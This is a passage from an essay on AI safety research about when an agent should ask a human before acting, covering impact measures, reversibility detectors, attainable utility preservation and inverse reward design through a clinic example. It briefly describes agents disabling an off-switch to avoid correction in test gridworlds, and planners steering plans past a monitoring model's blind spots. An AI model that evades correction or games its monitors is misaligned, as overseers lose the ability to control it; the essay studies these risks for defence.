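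This makes the conjecture less threatening, but it also shows that an "objective" measure relies on a fact about human values when its designers assume that people have no goals of the never-even-once kind. That fact is very general and takes one sentence to write down, so it is much less than most of a value model.

The fact may also have exceptions. Wei Dai, another commenter, suggested that people might have the goal of never causing an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner conceded that impact measures don't prevent a system from harming minds it simulates. He thought this was a separate problem, and he doubted that the goal was "never" rather than "as little as possible".

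Turner challenged his critics to name a terrible scenario with low objective impact. He used "objective impact" for effects that matter to agents with almost any goals, such as those of a meteor hitting the Earth. He hadn't seen such a scenario yet but allowed that one could exist. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, a collection of doubts about his own line of research, he included an answer he credited to Paul Christiano. Christiano thinks the most likely bad outcome is gradual. In this scenario, increasingly powerful AI makes the world change faster and become more complicated, until people have to rely on AI to achieve their goals and no longer choose their own direction. But people also want AI to make very large changes, such as helping to enforce agreements and improve institutions. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible situations involve more objective impact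 than the intended ones.

Christiano's scenario is a problem for any kind of detection, because no single choice in it has to stand out. An AI adviser might write 10,000 memos for a government, each a little harder to follow than the last. If its principal eventually can't understand the policy he is signing, there may have been no single memo that the adviser should have stopped to ask about. Turner replied that a good measure would limit how far each system could push the world, which would help slow things down. That seems right, but slowing everything down doesn't identify which changes people would object to.

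Turner also warned against believing that no measure could have all three properties, because it's often hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it". He later guessed, with low confidence, that designers might have to choose two out of three: a system that can have large effects, a measure that works without a given ontology (a list of the sorts of thing the world contains), and a measure that assumes little or nothing about values. If so, a system that started with a suitable list could avoid catastrophes and do a lot of good without knowing much about what people prefer. Choosing the list would still take some judgement about what people might mind, as it did for the agents in the previous section that ask permission for each feature they change.

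In a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who designed one of the best-known impact measures, said she pretty much agreed with Shah's point that a useful impact measure can't be independent of values. She gave an example from another researcher, Stuart Armstrong, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People may not care if the water is ordinary, but they do if it's special in some way. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested a case with larger effects. A butterfly's wings may change the whole world's weather a year later, and nobody would count that as a side effect. An agent that deliberately steered a hurricane into an important city would also have changed the weather, and Filan wondered how the two cases differ, other than that people care about one of them.

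Krakovna's agreement is some evidence for the conjecture, since she had every reason to hope that Shah was wrong, but it is expert opinion, not proof. Even if the conjecture is true, it shows only that a safe and useful measure must contain *some* information about human values. In the bucket example, the agent needs to know that the water in this bucket is special to someone, which it could learn from a label on the bucket. The conjecture is also about measures that prevent every catastrophe by themselves. A detector that passes its doubtful cases to a person needs less information, because the person will allow the harmless ones.

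### A list of concerns without the weights

Answering Turner's request for reasons to be pessimistic, Krakovna wrote that independence from values isn't very important in itself. She thought the relevant test is whether an impact measure is easier to design than a general method for learning human values. A measure could pass by using a broad sample of the things people care about and relying on generalisation for the rest. She wrote that choosing the sample might not be easy but was unlikely to be as hard as learning human values in general.

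A simple version for the clinic would be a list of four things people care about: bodies, property, privacy and reputation. The agent doesn't know how much people care about each. When it considers moving the staff medical notes, it recognizes that this affects privacy. It can't weigh the staff's privacy against a working disk, so it asks the manager, who can make that decision and would want to be asked.

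They also lead to many questions she wouldn't want. Deleting a temporary file is a change to somebody's property, and nearly every email has some effect on somebody's reputation. Suppose that 300 of the agent's 1,000 monthly choices affect something on the list, including all five that matter. If it asks about all 300, it misses nothing, but 295 of the questions are false alarms. To get down to 50, it has to assign weights, although very crude ones, by recognizing that a diagnosis is much more private than a holiday date and that a folder of scanned letters is worth more than a cache.

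An agent that could apply the four words on the list as people do would also have to know far more than four facts. A person who uses the word "privacy", for example, knows that a doctor may read a patient's notes to treat him but not out of curiosity, and that a nurse may not mind her colleagues knowing her birthday but may mind them knowing her age. Yudkowsky argues that such words seem simple because people already have the complexity of human values built into them, so a category like "bad impact" sounds obvious to them and they underestimate how hard it is to teach.

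Even so, the agent with the list wouldn't know how to trade off one concern against another, whose interests come first when they conflict, or what people would say after thinking it over. Doctors who agree that confidentiality and safety both matter can still disagree about whether to tell a patient's wife that he has an infection she might catch. The agent would recognise that as a hard case but wouldn't know what to do.

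Whether the list is "most of" a value model depends on how one measures. Knowledge of what counts as private, harmful or insulting may well be the larger part of the facts a system has to learn. But that knowledge alone would let the system make a much smaller share of decisions unaided, because choosing between two things people care about also requires knowing how much weight to give each. Detection requires only a crude understanding of nearly everything people care about, while resolving a particular choice requires a much more detailed understanding of just the concerns involved.

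Vaniver, who also answered Turner, described a way of training a system that fits this difference. Trainers could ask how different two scenarios are, or in what way, rather than the usual question of which is better. The system would then learn which parts of the world are relevant before it learned which ones to prefer. Vaniver hoped that this would make other problems easier but doubted that it dealt with the main obstacles to giving a system values. He also thought that work on impact measures wasn't a real simplification of alignment. Someone with a solution to alignment would probably use an impact measure to implement it, he wrote, but finding the measure separately didn't seem to bring the solution closer.

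An agent can pick up some of this knowledge without being taught. Krakovna mentioned a method that effectively learns an impact measure just from the state of the world when the agent starts work. The idea is that people have already arranged things to suit themselves. If there's an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

In the clinic, somebody put the medical notes in a restricted folder. An agent that asks before loosening any restriction a person has set would therefore ask about the notes, even if it didn't know that people mind colleagues reading about their health. This is probably the best reply to the medical-notes example that doesn't use a value model, but it depends on how carefully people have set the restrictions. If the clinic's software restricts every new folder automatically, the agent will ask about the stationery orders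 too. It will also move a copy of the notes anywhere without asking if somebody once saved that copy in an open folder and forgot about it.

### Predicting what people would object to

Designers might not need to write a list. In the comments on *Low impact*, one commenter proposed that an agent should avoid changing a variable if it predicts that a person, when asked, would call the change problematic. The agent would then learn what is important as a by-product of learning to predict what people say.

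The commenter argued that such an agent should do at least as well as one with a fixed measure of impact. Suppose the agent can't learn the complicated idea of an important change but can learn the simpler idea of a big change. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, it can at least give each big change a 1 per cent chance of being important. Anything more it learns about people's objections will improve on that estimate.

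Giving every big change a one per cent chance of being important doesn't help the agent choose which ones to ask about, however. Suppose the clinic's agent considers 500 big changes a year, of which five are important. Its estimate is correct on average, but if the manager has time for 50 questions a year and the agent picks the changes at random, it will catch an important one about once every two years. To do better, it has to learn what makes some big changes more objectionable than others, and each thing it learns adds to its value model.

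Yudkowsky worried that this learning would go wrong. He expected any procedure strong enough to catch the disasters to produce a huge number of false alarms, because the system would lack the information or capacity to tell the difference. He also thought the system might learn a peculiar version of the category that agreed with people's answers during training but failed later, when it had new options. He compared this to the way a certain pattern of static can fool an image-recognition program. A planner that tries to get its plans past the predictor makes such a failure more likely, because it may search out the plans the predictor misjudges. Yudkowsky wanted programmers to find an idea of low impact they could understand, so they would know what the system was generalising from its examples.

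The commenter had a similar change in mind, from a weak agent that proposes dumb plans to a smarter one whose plans are partly optimised to look low-impact. But the commenter thought learning had a better track record than working things out by hand, and saw little sign that low impact had a clean definition.

The worry about false alarms should shrink as predictors learn more. The worry about odd generalisation is harder to dismiss. Even if a predictor agreed with people about every plan they had ever seen, that would be limited evidence of how it would judge a kind of plan nobody had thought of.

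### What language models already know

Yudkowsky was right that a system had "no way to deduce a priori" which variables are important, but a language model can learn this from text. It is trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people complain, apologise, sue each other and give advice, which contains a lot of information about what they mind. Given a description of a treatment that raises serotonin, a current model will very likely mention mood, and it could probably explain why somebody might object to throwing away a frozen brain.

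In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people who worry about alignment should take more notice of this. Human values were supposed to be hard to specify because they are so complex, he wrote, yet GPT-4 could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person. It could also give these judgments in writing, so he thought developers could ask a later model about outcomes and use its answers as an adequate human value function.

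The usual response was that nobody had expected it to be hard to get an AI system to *understand* human values, and that the hard part was always getting it to care about them. Yudkowsky's 2024 note to his essay on wishes makes the same distinction. Barnett knew this distinction and thought it missed his point. In his view, language models actually carry out instructions as people intended them, rather than only predicting what people intend.

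A detector doesn't need to have human values as its goal, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. Developers could have one model do the work and a second model read each action beforehand and predict whether anyone affected would mind. The second model has to predict accurately and report honestly, but it can predict what people would mind without sharing their values, as a con artist does.

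Using a language model makes detection much easier, but it also changes the claim. People who favour coarse triggers first argued that a system can detect important choices while knowing little about human values. Someone who relies on a language model concedes that detection may take a great deal of this knowledge, but replies that the system already has it. This leaves only part of the original claim, that a rough value model is enough and that it need not be the agent's goal.

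That is still worth having. An average stranger would notice something wrong with putting staff medical notes where all staff can read them. The clinic would be glad if he mentioned it but wouldn't let him decide who can see the notes.

Some choices also remain hard to resolve however much a system knows about people in general. One commenter on instruction-following gave the example of a man who is trying to give up smoking and failing. On one interpretation, he doesn't really want to smoke and the cigarettes are a mistake, while on another, he does want to smoke and his attempts to stop are the mistake. If he tells an agent to repeat last month's shopping, which included cigarettes, an agent with a good general knowledge of people will recognize that this may be worth a question, but it won't know which interpretation he would endorse.

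Barnett's evidence is limited, though, because anyone who asks GPT-4 whether it would be bad for all staff to be able to read each other's medical notes has already detected the issue. An agent at work gets no such hint. Having a second model review every action raises the question each time, but that model can judge only what is in the description it reads, and nothing in "move folder HR_7 from disk C to disk D" is objectionable. An action also has more consequences than any agent could trace, and there's no general shortcut for finding the ones that people would care about. So a model may give excellent answers about values and still not notice when those values apply, which is why tests of moral sensitivity present a situation without saying what is wrong with it.

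### Gaps that hide the question

Turner also wanted impact measures to be independent of values so that they would not have "shared points of failure" with the system's learned values. Designers want such a measure in case the system has learned human values wrongly. If the measure uses what the system has learned, it will be wrong in the same places and fail when they need it.

For example, the clinic's manager tells the agent to put the staff phone list on the website. Names and extension numbers are usually harmless, so the agent publishes them without asking, even though it understands privacy well. But one of the nurses has left a violent husband, who doesn't know where she works. Knowing about him, or thinking of people in her position, would have been enough to show the agent both that there was a question and what the answer probably was.

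Not knowing how to weigh two considerations is less dangerous than missing one of them, because an agent that can't tell whether privacy or patient care should come first can recognize that it is unsure and ask. The manager can't learn much about what the agent misses by checking how sensible its questions are. They may all be sensible because they come from the areas it understands.

A second model may catch fewer of the first model's mistakes than one would expect. Suppose that each model misses 100 out of 1,000 important choices. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 10 of the same choices, so the second model will catch about nine-tenths of what the first missed. But if they learned from much the same text, they may share some gaps. If shared gaps cause 50 of each model's 100 mistakes, both will miss those 50 choices and two or three others, so the second model will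 catch only about half of what the first missed.

Coarse triggers also miss many things, but for different reasons. If the clinic requires the manager's approval for anything posted on its public website, the agent will stop before publishing the phone list, whether or not it judges the numbers to be sensitive. The manager may know about the nurse's husband, or she may show the list to the staff before approving it. A trigger that doesn't use any information about values can therefore be worth keeping even alongside a model with extensive information about them, as long as it doesn't go off so often that people stop paying attention.

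Krakovna suggested on AXRP, though she wasn't very certain, that an impact measure could still be useful even if it drew on human preferences. The system would have a separate, explicit part for keeping its impact low, which people might find easier to interpret than one large model of everything they want. If the clinic's agent listed its concerns this way, the manager could read them and might notice that none covered people who are in danger from someone they know. She would be much less likely to find that gap by reading the questions the agent asked.

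## Can irreversibility and heavy resource use be recognised without knowing what people value?

Whether the clinic can recover a deleted folder depends on its backups, and the price of extra storage depends on the supplier. Neither depends on what the manager cares about, so irreversibility and expense may be good triggers for an agent with a limited model of people's values. Someone must still decide what the agent would have to restore before it can check whether it could undo an action. Researchers' formulas for irreversibility and expense make it fairly easy to see where such decisions come in.

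### Counting the states an agent can no longer reach

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) begins with two examples. One agent has to cross a room quickly, and the shortest path would break a vase. Another has to make an omelette, which means breaking eggs. Both would do something irreversible, but only the first can finish its task without doing so. A ban on irreversible acts would save the vase but also rule out the omelette. Krakovna and colleagues instead subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, large enough that the first agent walks around the vase but small enough that the second still makes the omelette.

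To calculate the penalty, the agent needs a list *S* of the possible states of the world. *R(x; y)* is how easily it can get from state *x* to state *y*. This is 1 if it is already there, 0 if it can't get there, and otherwise something in between that depends on luck and, in one version, on the number of steps. The relative reachability penalty is

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

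Here *s<sub>t</sub>* is the actual state and *s′<sub>t</sub>* is a baseline, such as the state the room would be in if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across the states in the list, ignoring gains.

Suppose the agent can stand at either end of the room and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. While the vase is whole, the agent can reach all four. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase, so the penalty is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If it walks around the vase, the penalty is 0.

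The agent can work this out without knowing that anybody likes vases. But the size of the penalty comes from counting states and has no particular connection with how much the owner would mind. Permanently scuffing a skirting board would also get a penalty of 0.5 if the list of states recorded scuffs and left out the vase. If the room held 100 vases, breaking the first would rule out half of all the states and score 0.5, while breaking the other 99 would together add slightly less than 0.5. Relative reachability does at least distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, whereas a simpler measure that checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline gives both the maximum penalty.

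Krakovna and colleagues note that people care much more about being able to reach some states than others, and suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would make the penalty more sensible, but the weights would be a value model, or a large part of one.

Values also entered their experiments less obviously, through β, a number that sets how much the penalty counts against the reward. For each combination of penalty and test, they tried eight settings of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that did best on a score, hidden from the agent, that reflected what the designers really wanted. This is a fair way to compare penalty formulas, but a clinic whose agent asked whenever the penalty exceeded some threshold would have to choose that threshold without such a score.

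The designer must also choose a baseline to compare the world with, and a bad one makes the agent behave strangely. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. An agent that compares the world with how it was at the start takes the dish off the belt, because the customer would irreversibly eat it. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect a reward for the rescue, and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken anyway.

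Both problems disappear if the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. But doing nothing isn't always a sensible baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will crash, which would spill any coffee in the car, so an agent at the wheel would receive no penalty for spilling it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline there, but admit that it is hard to define without reference to the task.

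The exact calculation also has to cover every pair of states, which is possible in a gridworld (a simulated world of a few squares) but not on a clinic's disk. If each of just 40 files can be present or deleted, there are about a trillion states. The agent would have to use a sample of representative states, and somebody would have to decide what they should represent.

### Learning which way events run

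An agent that can learn from experience which changes are hard to undo doesn't have to list every state. A film of a glass shattering looks wrong when played backwards, while a film of someone crossing a room may look normal either way. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) uses the order of events in a similar way. Its program takes two observations from a recording of an agent's behaviour, shuffles them, and learns to predict which came first. If it can predict the order with high confidence, it classifies the change between them as irreversible. It needs no labels or information about the agent's reward.

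They also proved that, in principle, the method's estimate of an action's reversibility is always at least half the chance that the agent, behaving as it usually does, will return to where it was. A very low estimate therefore means that the agent is unlikely to return, although a different agent might be able to.

The results were good for such a simple idea. In one test, an agent had to cross a plot of land where grass turned brown when stepped on. With a detector rejecting actions that seemed too hard to reverse, the agent learned to reach its goal without spoiling any grass, even during training. In another, a program tried to balance a pole by choosing moves at random, and the detector blocked some of them. The pole seemed able to stay up indefinitely in trials of up to 50,000 steps, while two standard learning agents managed at most 1,152 and 2,801. The detector had learned from random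 attempts that lasted about 20 steps on average.

These results show that an agent can learn to detect irreversibility without a value model. They are weaker evidence that it can detect importance, because the tests contained few irreversible changes that nobody would mind. The method also depends on how the recorded agent behaved. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if an agent always visits one state before another, the program may classify the change as irreversible even if it can be undone. If the clinic's agent had only moved files from disk C to disk D, the program might wrongly classify those moves as irreversible.

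*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) replaces the prediction with a running average of how often the agent gets back to its previous state within *K* steps of an action. The agent also returns to the previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a simple game about walking beside a cliff, this cut falls by more than 99.8 per cent. But the agent goes back by resetting the simulation, which the clinic can't do. The designer must also choose *K*. If it covers a day, a folder that takes a week to recover from an off-site backup counts as permanently lost.

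Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, identify another weakness in detectors that rely on the order of events. An object lying on the floor beyond a robot's reach looks the same from one moment to the next, as does an object resting safely on a table, so the order of the observations gives the detector no useful information in either case. Their test saves the exact state of a simulation, tries various ways of recovering, and counts the state as irreversible if none works.

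In one pair of simulations, a robot arm pushed objects off a table equally often, but one of the tables had a shelf below its edge that the arm could reach. Up to 95 per cent of runs without the shelf ended with an object the robot couldn't retrieve, compared with none of the runs with it. Whether the robot can retrieve an object depends on the arm, the table and the shelf, not on anybody's values. But Shaik and Venkataraman had to decide what counted as recovery. They chose a return to the range of conditions in which the task normally starts, a standard that a scratched object could still meet.

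The timing of the check matters too. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes PAINT, a robot-learning system that uses a learned classifier to check whether the agent's current state is irreversible. Checking the current state can help when a robot has fallen over, since someone can pick it up, but an agent that might permanently delete a folder needs to ask before it does so.

### Why caution can come before values

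An agent might correctly predict that it can't undo an action and still have no idea whether anyone would want to undo it. The classic argument for waiting anyway comes from economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a choice between preserving a virgin redwood forest and opening it to logging, when nobody yet knows how the costs and benefits compare. Officials who preserve the forest can still log it later, but they can't restore it once it has been logged. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefits of logging should be adjusted downwards to reflect the loss of the option to preserve the forest.

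For example, suppose logging a forest now is worth 10. If it stays standing, it is equally likely to be worth 16 or nothing, which averages 8, so officials who had to make a final decision now would log it. But suppose a survey will reveal the forest's value within a year, and logging it then would be worth 9. If the officials wait, they have an equal chance of keeping the forest or logging it, for an average of 12.5, which is 2.5 more than logging now.

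Economists measure the benefit in two ways, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The first is the value of learning if the forest is preserved, which is 3.5 here because officials who waited a year and learned nothing would log and get 9. The second is the net value of preserving the forest when the officials expect to learn, which is 2.5.

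The clinic's agent can wait by escalating to the manager, who may answer within minutes. But waiting helps only if the answer could change the decision. If the forest could never be worth more than 8, no survey result would justify keeping it, and the officials should log it straight away.

*Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes a later paper in which Fisher gave three conditions for an option to have this extra value. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be some prospect of learning more with time, and at least one alternative must be irreversible. If nobody at the clinic can identify the contents of a folder and nobody ever will, the agent learns nothing by keeping it another year. Even when the agent would learn something, the loss from delay can outweigh the benefit. In the forest example, waiting would be a mistake if it reduced the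 value of logging from 10 to less than 4.

Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD mentions fishing fleets, which are hard to convert to other uses. Sunstein, a legal scholar, makes the same point about climate policy, where it may be impossible to recover either emissions or the money spent reducing them. Fisher therefore thought it unclear, in the abstract, whether uncertainty was a reason to invest sooner or later.

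The clinic could easily face this problem. If the disk fills up tonight, a scanner may lose its images because it has nowhere to save them. The agent can't follow a rule to choose the reversible option, because neither deleting the folder nor leaving it is reversible. It can still detect that the choice matters and call the manager. But if she doesn't answer, it has to weigh old letters against new scans, and the argument about options no longer helps.

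Sometimes an agent learns more by acting than by waiting. It can convert a copy of one file with the unfamiliar tool and check the result. The forest example assumed an all-or-nothing choice, but officials might log one corner first. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the usual conclusions need changing when many levels of development are possible.

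### Almost any act is irreversible

Sunstein's main objection is that the word "irreversible" fits any act described narrowly enough, because time runs in only one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working can never work that afternoon. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it down later, but it can never use the land for something else that May.

A good baseline deals with part of this, because the afternoon passes whether or not the agent acts. But the agent's actions may also leave traces. If the description of the clinic's disk includes a permanent activity log, opening a file adds a line that the agent can never remove. Opening a file could then score 0.5, the same as deleting one. Designers would make an easy value judgement and leave the log out of the description, because nobody minds an extra line in it.

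Sunstein also argues that permanence is no reason for caution unless the change is bad and large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody needs a special policy to prevent it. He describes irreversibility as "a kind of amplifier" of the size of a harm. An agent that asks whenever a change is irreversible will therefore ask about many changes that don't matter. Such false alarms might lead a government to abandon useful projects, but at the clinic they lead only to unnecessary questions, which are tolerable if there aren't too many.

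### Spending limits and the ability to do other things

To apply a spending limit, the agent adds up the resources an action uses and checks whether the total exceeds the limit. The designer has to decide which resources count (money, computing time, staff hours) and over what period. With a limit of 1,000 euros per purchase, the agent could buy the 30,000 euros' worth of storage in 40 instalments of 750 euros without ever asking anyone. A limit of 1,000 euros per month would catch this, but if the clinic normally spends 900 euros a week on gloves and bandages, the limit would also flag those purchases in the second week. The designer would need to subtract ordinary spending, which is a baseline like the ones above.

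A price contains some information about what people value, because it reflects what buyers will pay and sellers will accept. The agent can simply read the figure. But a spending limit doesn't protect things nobody sells. It wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the scanned letters, for example, because deleting them costs nothing. The right limit also depends on the clinic, since one that suits a small practice would constantly stop the agent in a large hospital.

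Turner developed a measure that covers resources without listing them. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, it goes by the name attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its real task. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it estimates how well it could achieve each one if it tried. It then receives a penalty for changing those abilities:

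$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

*R(s, a)* is the ordinary reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. *Q<sub>i</sub>(s, a)* is how well the agent could achieve goal *i* after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The measure counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this because an agent that prevents people from switching it off keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, and a penalty for losses alone wouldn't penalise that. Counting gains also makes the measure broader than a spending limit. For example, opening a line of credit increases what an agent can do before it spends anything.

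Suppose the clinic's agent has three auxiliary goals: to print every document on the disk, to buy an ultrasound machine and to store new scans. It could currently achieve a value of 10 on each.

- Deleting the old folder lowers the printing goal to 9 and raises the storage goal to 11. The total change is 2 out of 30, or about 0.07.
- Buying storage lowers the ultrasound goal to 4 and raises the storage goal to 15, a change of 11 out of 30, or about 0.37.
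- Moving the medical notes changes none of them, so it scores 0.

If the agent asks whenever the score is above 0.05, it asks about the folder and the purchase. At a threshold of 0.1, it asks only about the purchase.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, where an agent could damage its surroundings by pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person, avoid correction by disabling an off-switch, or interfere with objects on a conveyor belt. The auxiliary goals were random numbers attached to the possible states, so they contained no information about what the designers wanted. An agent that planned ahead using this penalty passed all five tests. An ordinary agent failed three, and one using relative reachability failed two, though Turner and colleagues thought it would also pass with a better baseline and a penalty for gains. They used 30 random goals by default,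 but five were enough.

This is probably the best evidence that an agent can avoid damage without anyone telling it what damage is. Turner and colleagues think it works because an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. If a crate is stuck in a corner, the agent can't achieve any goal that needs the crate somewhere else. But the experimenters had chosen these worlds to test for side effects, and the worlds contained only a few objects. On a real computer disk, most random goals would concern temporary files and other things nobody cares about.

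For more complicated settings, they expect that designers could use a small number of auxiliary goals that are somewhat relevant to the task. In their example, an agent learns to handle vases, clean a factory and make widgets before it takes on a more ambitious job, and it is then careful with vases, floors and equipment. The designers who chose those earlier tasks would already have had a fair idea of what the factory's owners would want to protect.

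The designers also have to set λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never completed the task in tests that ended at the goal, because ending the test removed its ability to do anything else and the penalty for that outweighed the reward. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high value and lowering it until the agent is useful. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust a similar number automatically after each observed loss, but someone still has to decide what counts as a loss.

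### What putting the notes back would restore

The methods require similar choices from the designer:

| Trigger | What to include | What to compare with | Where to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | the variables that make up a state | doing nothing at that moment | average loss of reachable states |
| Learned reversibility | what the agent observes | the reverse order of events | confidence that the change runs one way |
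| Spending limit | which resources, over what period | ordinary spending | a sum of money |
| Attainable utility | the auxiliary goals | doing nothing at that moment | total change in ability |

For the medical notes, the relative reachability penalty depends on which variables the agent's description of the clinic includes. If the description records only where the files are, there are two states, with the notes in either the restricted folder or the open one. The agent can always move them back, so the penalty is 0. If the description also records whether the receptionist knows about her colleague's depression, there are four states. Once she has read the notes, the agent can reach only the two in which she knows, so the penalty is 0.5, the same as for the vase.

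The agent also has to work this out in advance. Just after it moves the notes, nobody has read them and it can still reach all four states. Krakovna and colleagues deal with delayed effects by comparing two forecasts, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing more, and one in which it doesn't act at all. The agent would need to predict that someone will probably look in the folder. That requires some knowledge of what receptionists do, but no view about privacy.

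*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) argues that a loss can be irreparable even when something can be done about it, because the remedy is not enough or because outsiders can never know whether it is. Both reasons seem to apply to the notes, since putting the files back doesn't restore the staff's confidentiality and the manager may never find out who read them.

Adding "what people know" to the description requires very little knowledge of what people value. The designer only has to realise once that people sometimes mind what others find out about them. But people can hardly ever unlearn something on purpose, so the agent would now treat nearly every message as irreversible. Moving the holiday rota would also score 0.5 once someone had read it.

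Suppose 600 of the agent's 1,000 monthly choices tell somebody something new. If the designer narrows the variable to information about a named person that reaches someone who couldn't see it before, perhaps 60 choices remain, including the rota and a list of birthdays. Narrowing it again to health information about a named person might leave eight. She can write each version in a sentence, but each relies on a more detailed judgement about what people mind than the one before. The last version is more or less a privacy rule, and it would miss a folder of disciplinary letters.

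A designer can therefore test for irreversibility without knowing what people value, but she needs some of that knowledge to write the description the test relies on. This fits Shah's conjecture that a measure can't be safe, useful and independent of values all at once. If she only has to name the broad kinds of thing people care about, she needs much less than a model of their values. She needs to know more as she tries to reduce false alarms.

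Her list will also have gaps. If she includes files, money and what people know but forgets promises, the agent may tell a worried patient, without checking first, that the doctor will ring tonight. If the doctor can't, the agent can send a second message saying so, and by its own description it will have put everything back as it was.

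## Can an agent tell when a situation is too new to handle alone?

A trigger for novelty seems to avoid the gaps in a designer's list, because the agent compares each situation with its own experience. If the clinic's agent has never told a patient that the doctor will ring, it can stop before doing so, just as it stops before using an unfamiliar conversion tool. It can do this even if nobody thought of promises in advance and it doesn't know why either choice might matter.

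But no situation is exactly like an earlier one. Every email the agent writes has different text, and every folder it moves has different contents. The agent has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to earlier ones to handle alone.

### Cases that the examples leave undecided

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call one version of this problem "inductive ambiguity identification". A system that learns what people want from examples should notice when the examples don't settle a new case, and ask a person only then.

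In an old parable, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. Every picture of a Soviet tank had been taken on a sunny day and every picture of an American tank on a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to measure brightness. Something similar happened in the laboratory of the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, where researchers made microscope slides of different bugs on different days. Their program told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

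The army's network should have detected that its training pictures included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and flagged any such picture for a person to check. Only the combination would have been new, since the training pictures included plenty of clouds and plenty of Soviet tanks. To detect the gap, the network would have to keep more than one explanation of its examples. "Soviet tanks have this shape" and "Soviet tanks are in bright pictures" both fit all the training pictures, but they give different answers for a Soviet tank on a cloudy day. A system that considers both explanations can flag the picture when their answers differ.

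The system does have to consider both explanations. Taylor and colleagues note that a classifier with a variable for how much light levels matter would automatically become unsure about the right pictures, but that "the trick is having the right variables", which is difficult in practice. For example, the clinic's manager may have approved 200 file moves, none involving staff records. She might approve any move between disks, or any move that doesn't show people their colleagues' medical details. Both explanations fit all 200 approvals. An agent will ask about the medical notes if it considers both, but not if it considers only the first. It is unlikely to consider the second unless it has some idea that people mind their colleagues seeing such details.

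The agent can't solve this by taking every possible explanation seriously, because it would never stop asking. For example, the 200 approvals are also consistent with a manager who objects to moving files whose names begin with Q, if none of the approved files had such a name.

Some standard methods for handling uncertainty also fall short. In active learning, a system chooses which questions to ask a person, often those it finds most ambiguous. *Reliable prediction*, an essay about predicting people's answers only where the predictions are reliable, warns that this can produce "weird" questions instead of informative ones. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one about 95 per cent of the time. Taylor and colleagues consider this insufficient when a single error could be highly undesirable. Conformal prediction also assumes that new cases resemble the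 old ones statistically, which may stop being true once people react to the system. In the tank example, the Soviets might start disguising their tanks.

### Weights that training never tested

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that can work out which parts of its instructions it shouldn't trust. An engineer, Alice, wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function that gives each kind of terrain a weight, but she imagines a world with only dirt, grass and targets. After its release, the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. Her function therefore gives lava an arbitrary value, and a robot that took the function literally might drive straight into it.

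Their robot treats the function as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she was more likely to write a function if that function produced good behaviour in the world she had in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here *w̃* is the weights Alice wrote, *w\** is the weights that reflect what she wants, and *M̃* is the training world. φ(ξ) counts how much of each terrain the robot crosses on a path ξ, π gives the paths the robot would take under Alice's weights, and β sets how good the robot assumes she is at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the weights she wrote to the weights she might want.

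No path in the training world crosses lava, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. Alice would have been equally likely to write the same function whether a square of lava was worth −10, 0 or 10 to her, so the robot remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start. It can learn something about her preferences on grass, because the weight on grass affected its route.

The robot then chooses the path with the best worst-case score across the weights it considers possible. If those weights include −10 for lava, it drives round the lava. In simulations where lava covered 5 per cent of the map, this robot entered the lava less often than one that took Alice's function literally. It avoided lava even when its sensors described each square with 50 numbers, none of which stood for lava. It did worse when Alice's function relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass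 or target, because the robot then had to plan with labels that didn't include lava.

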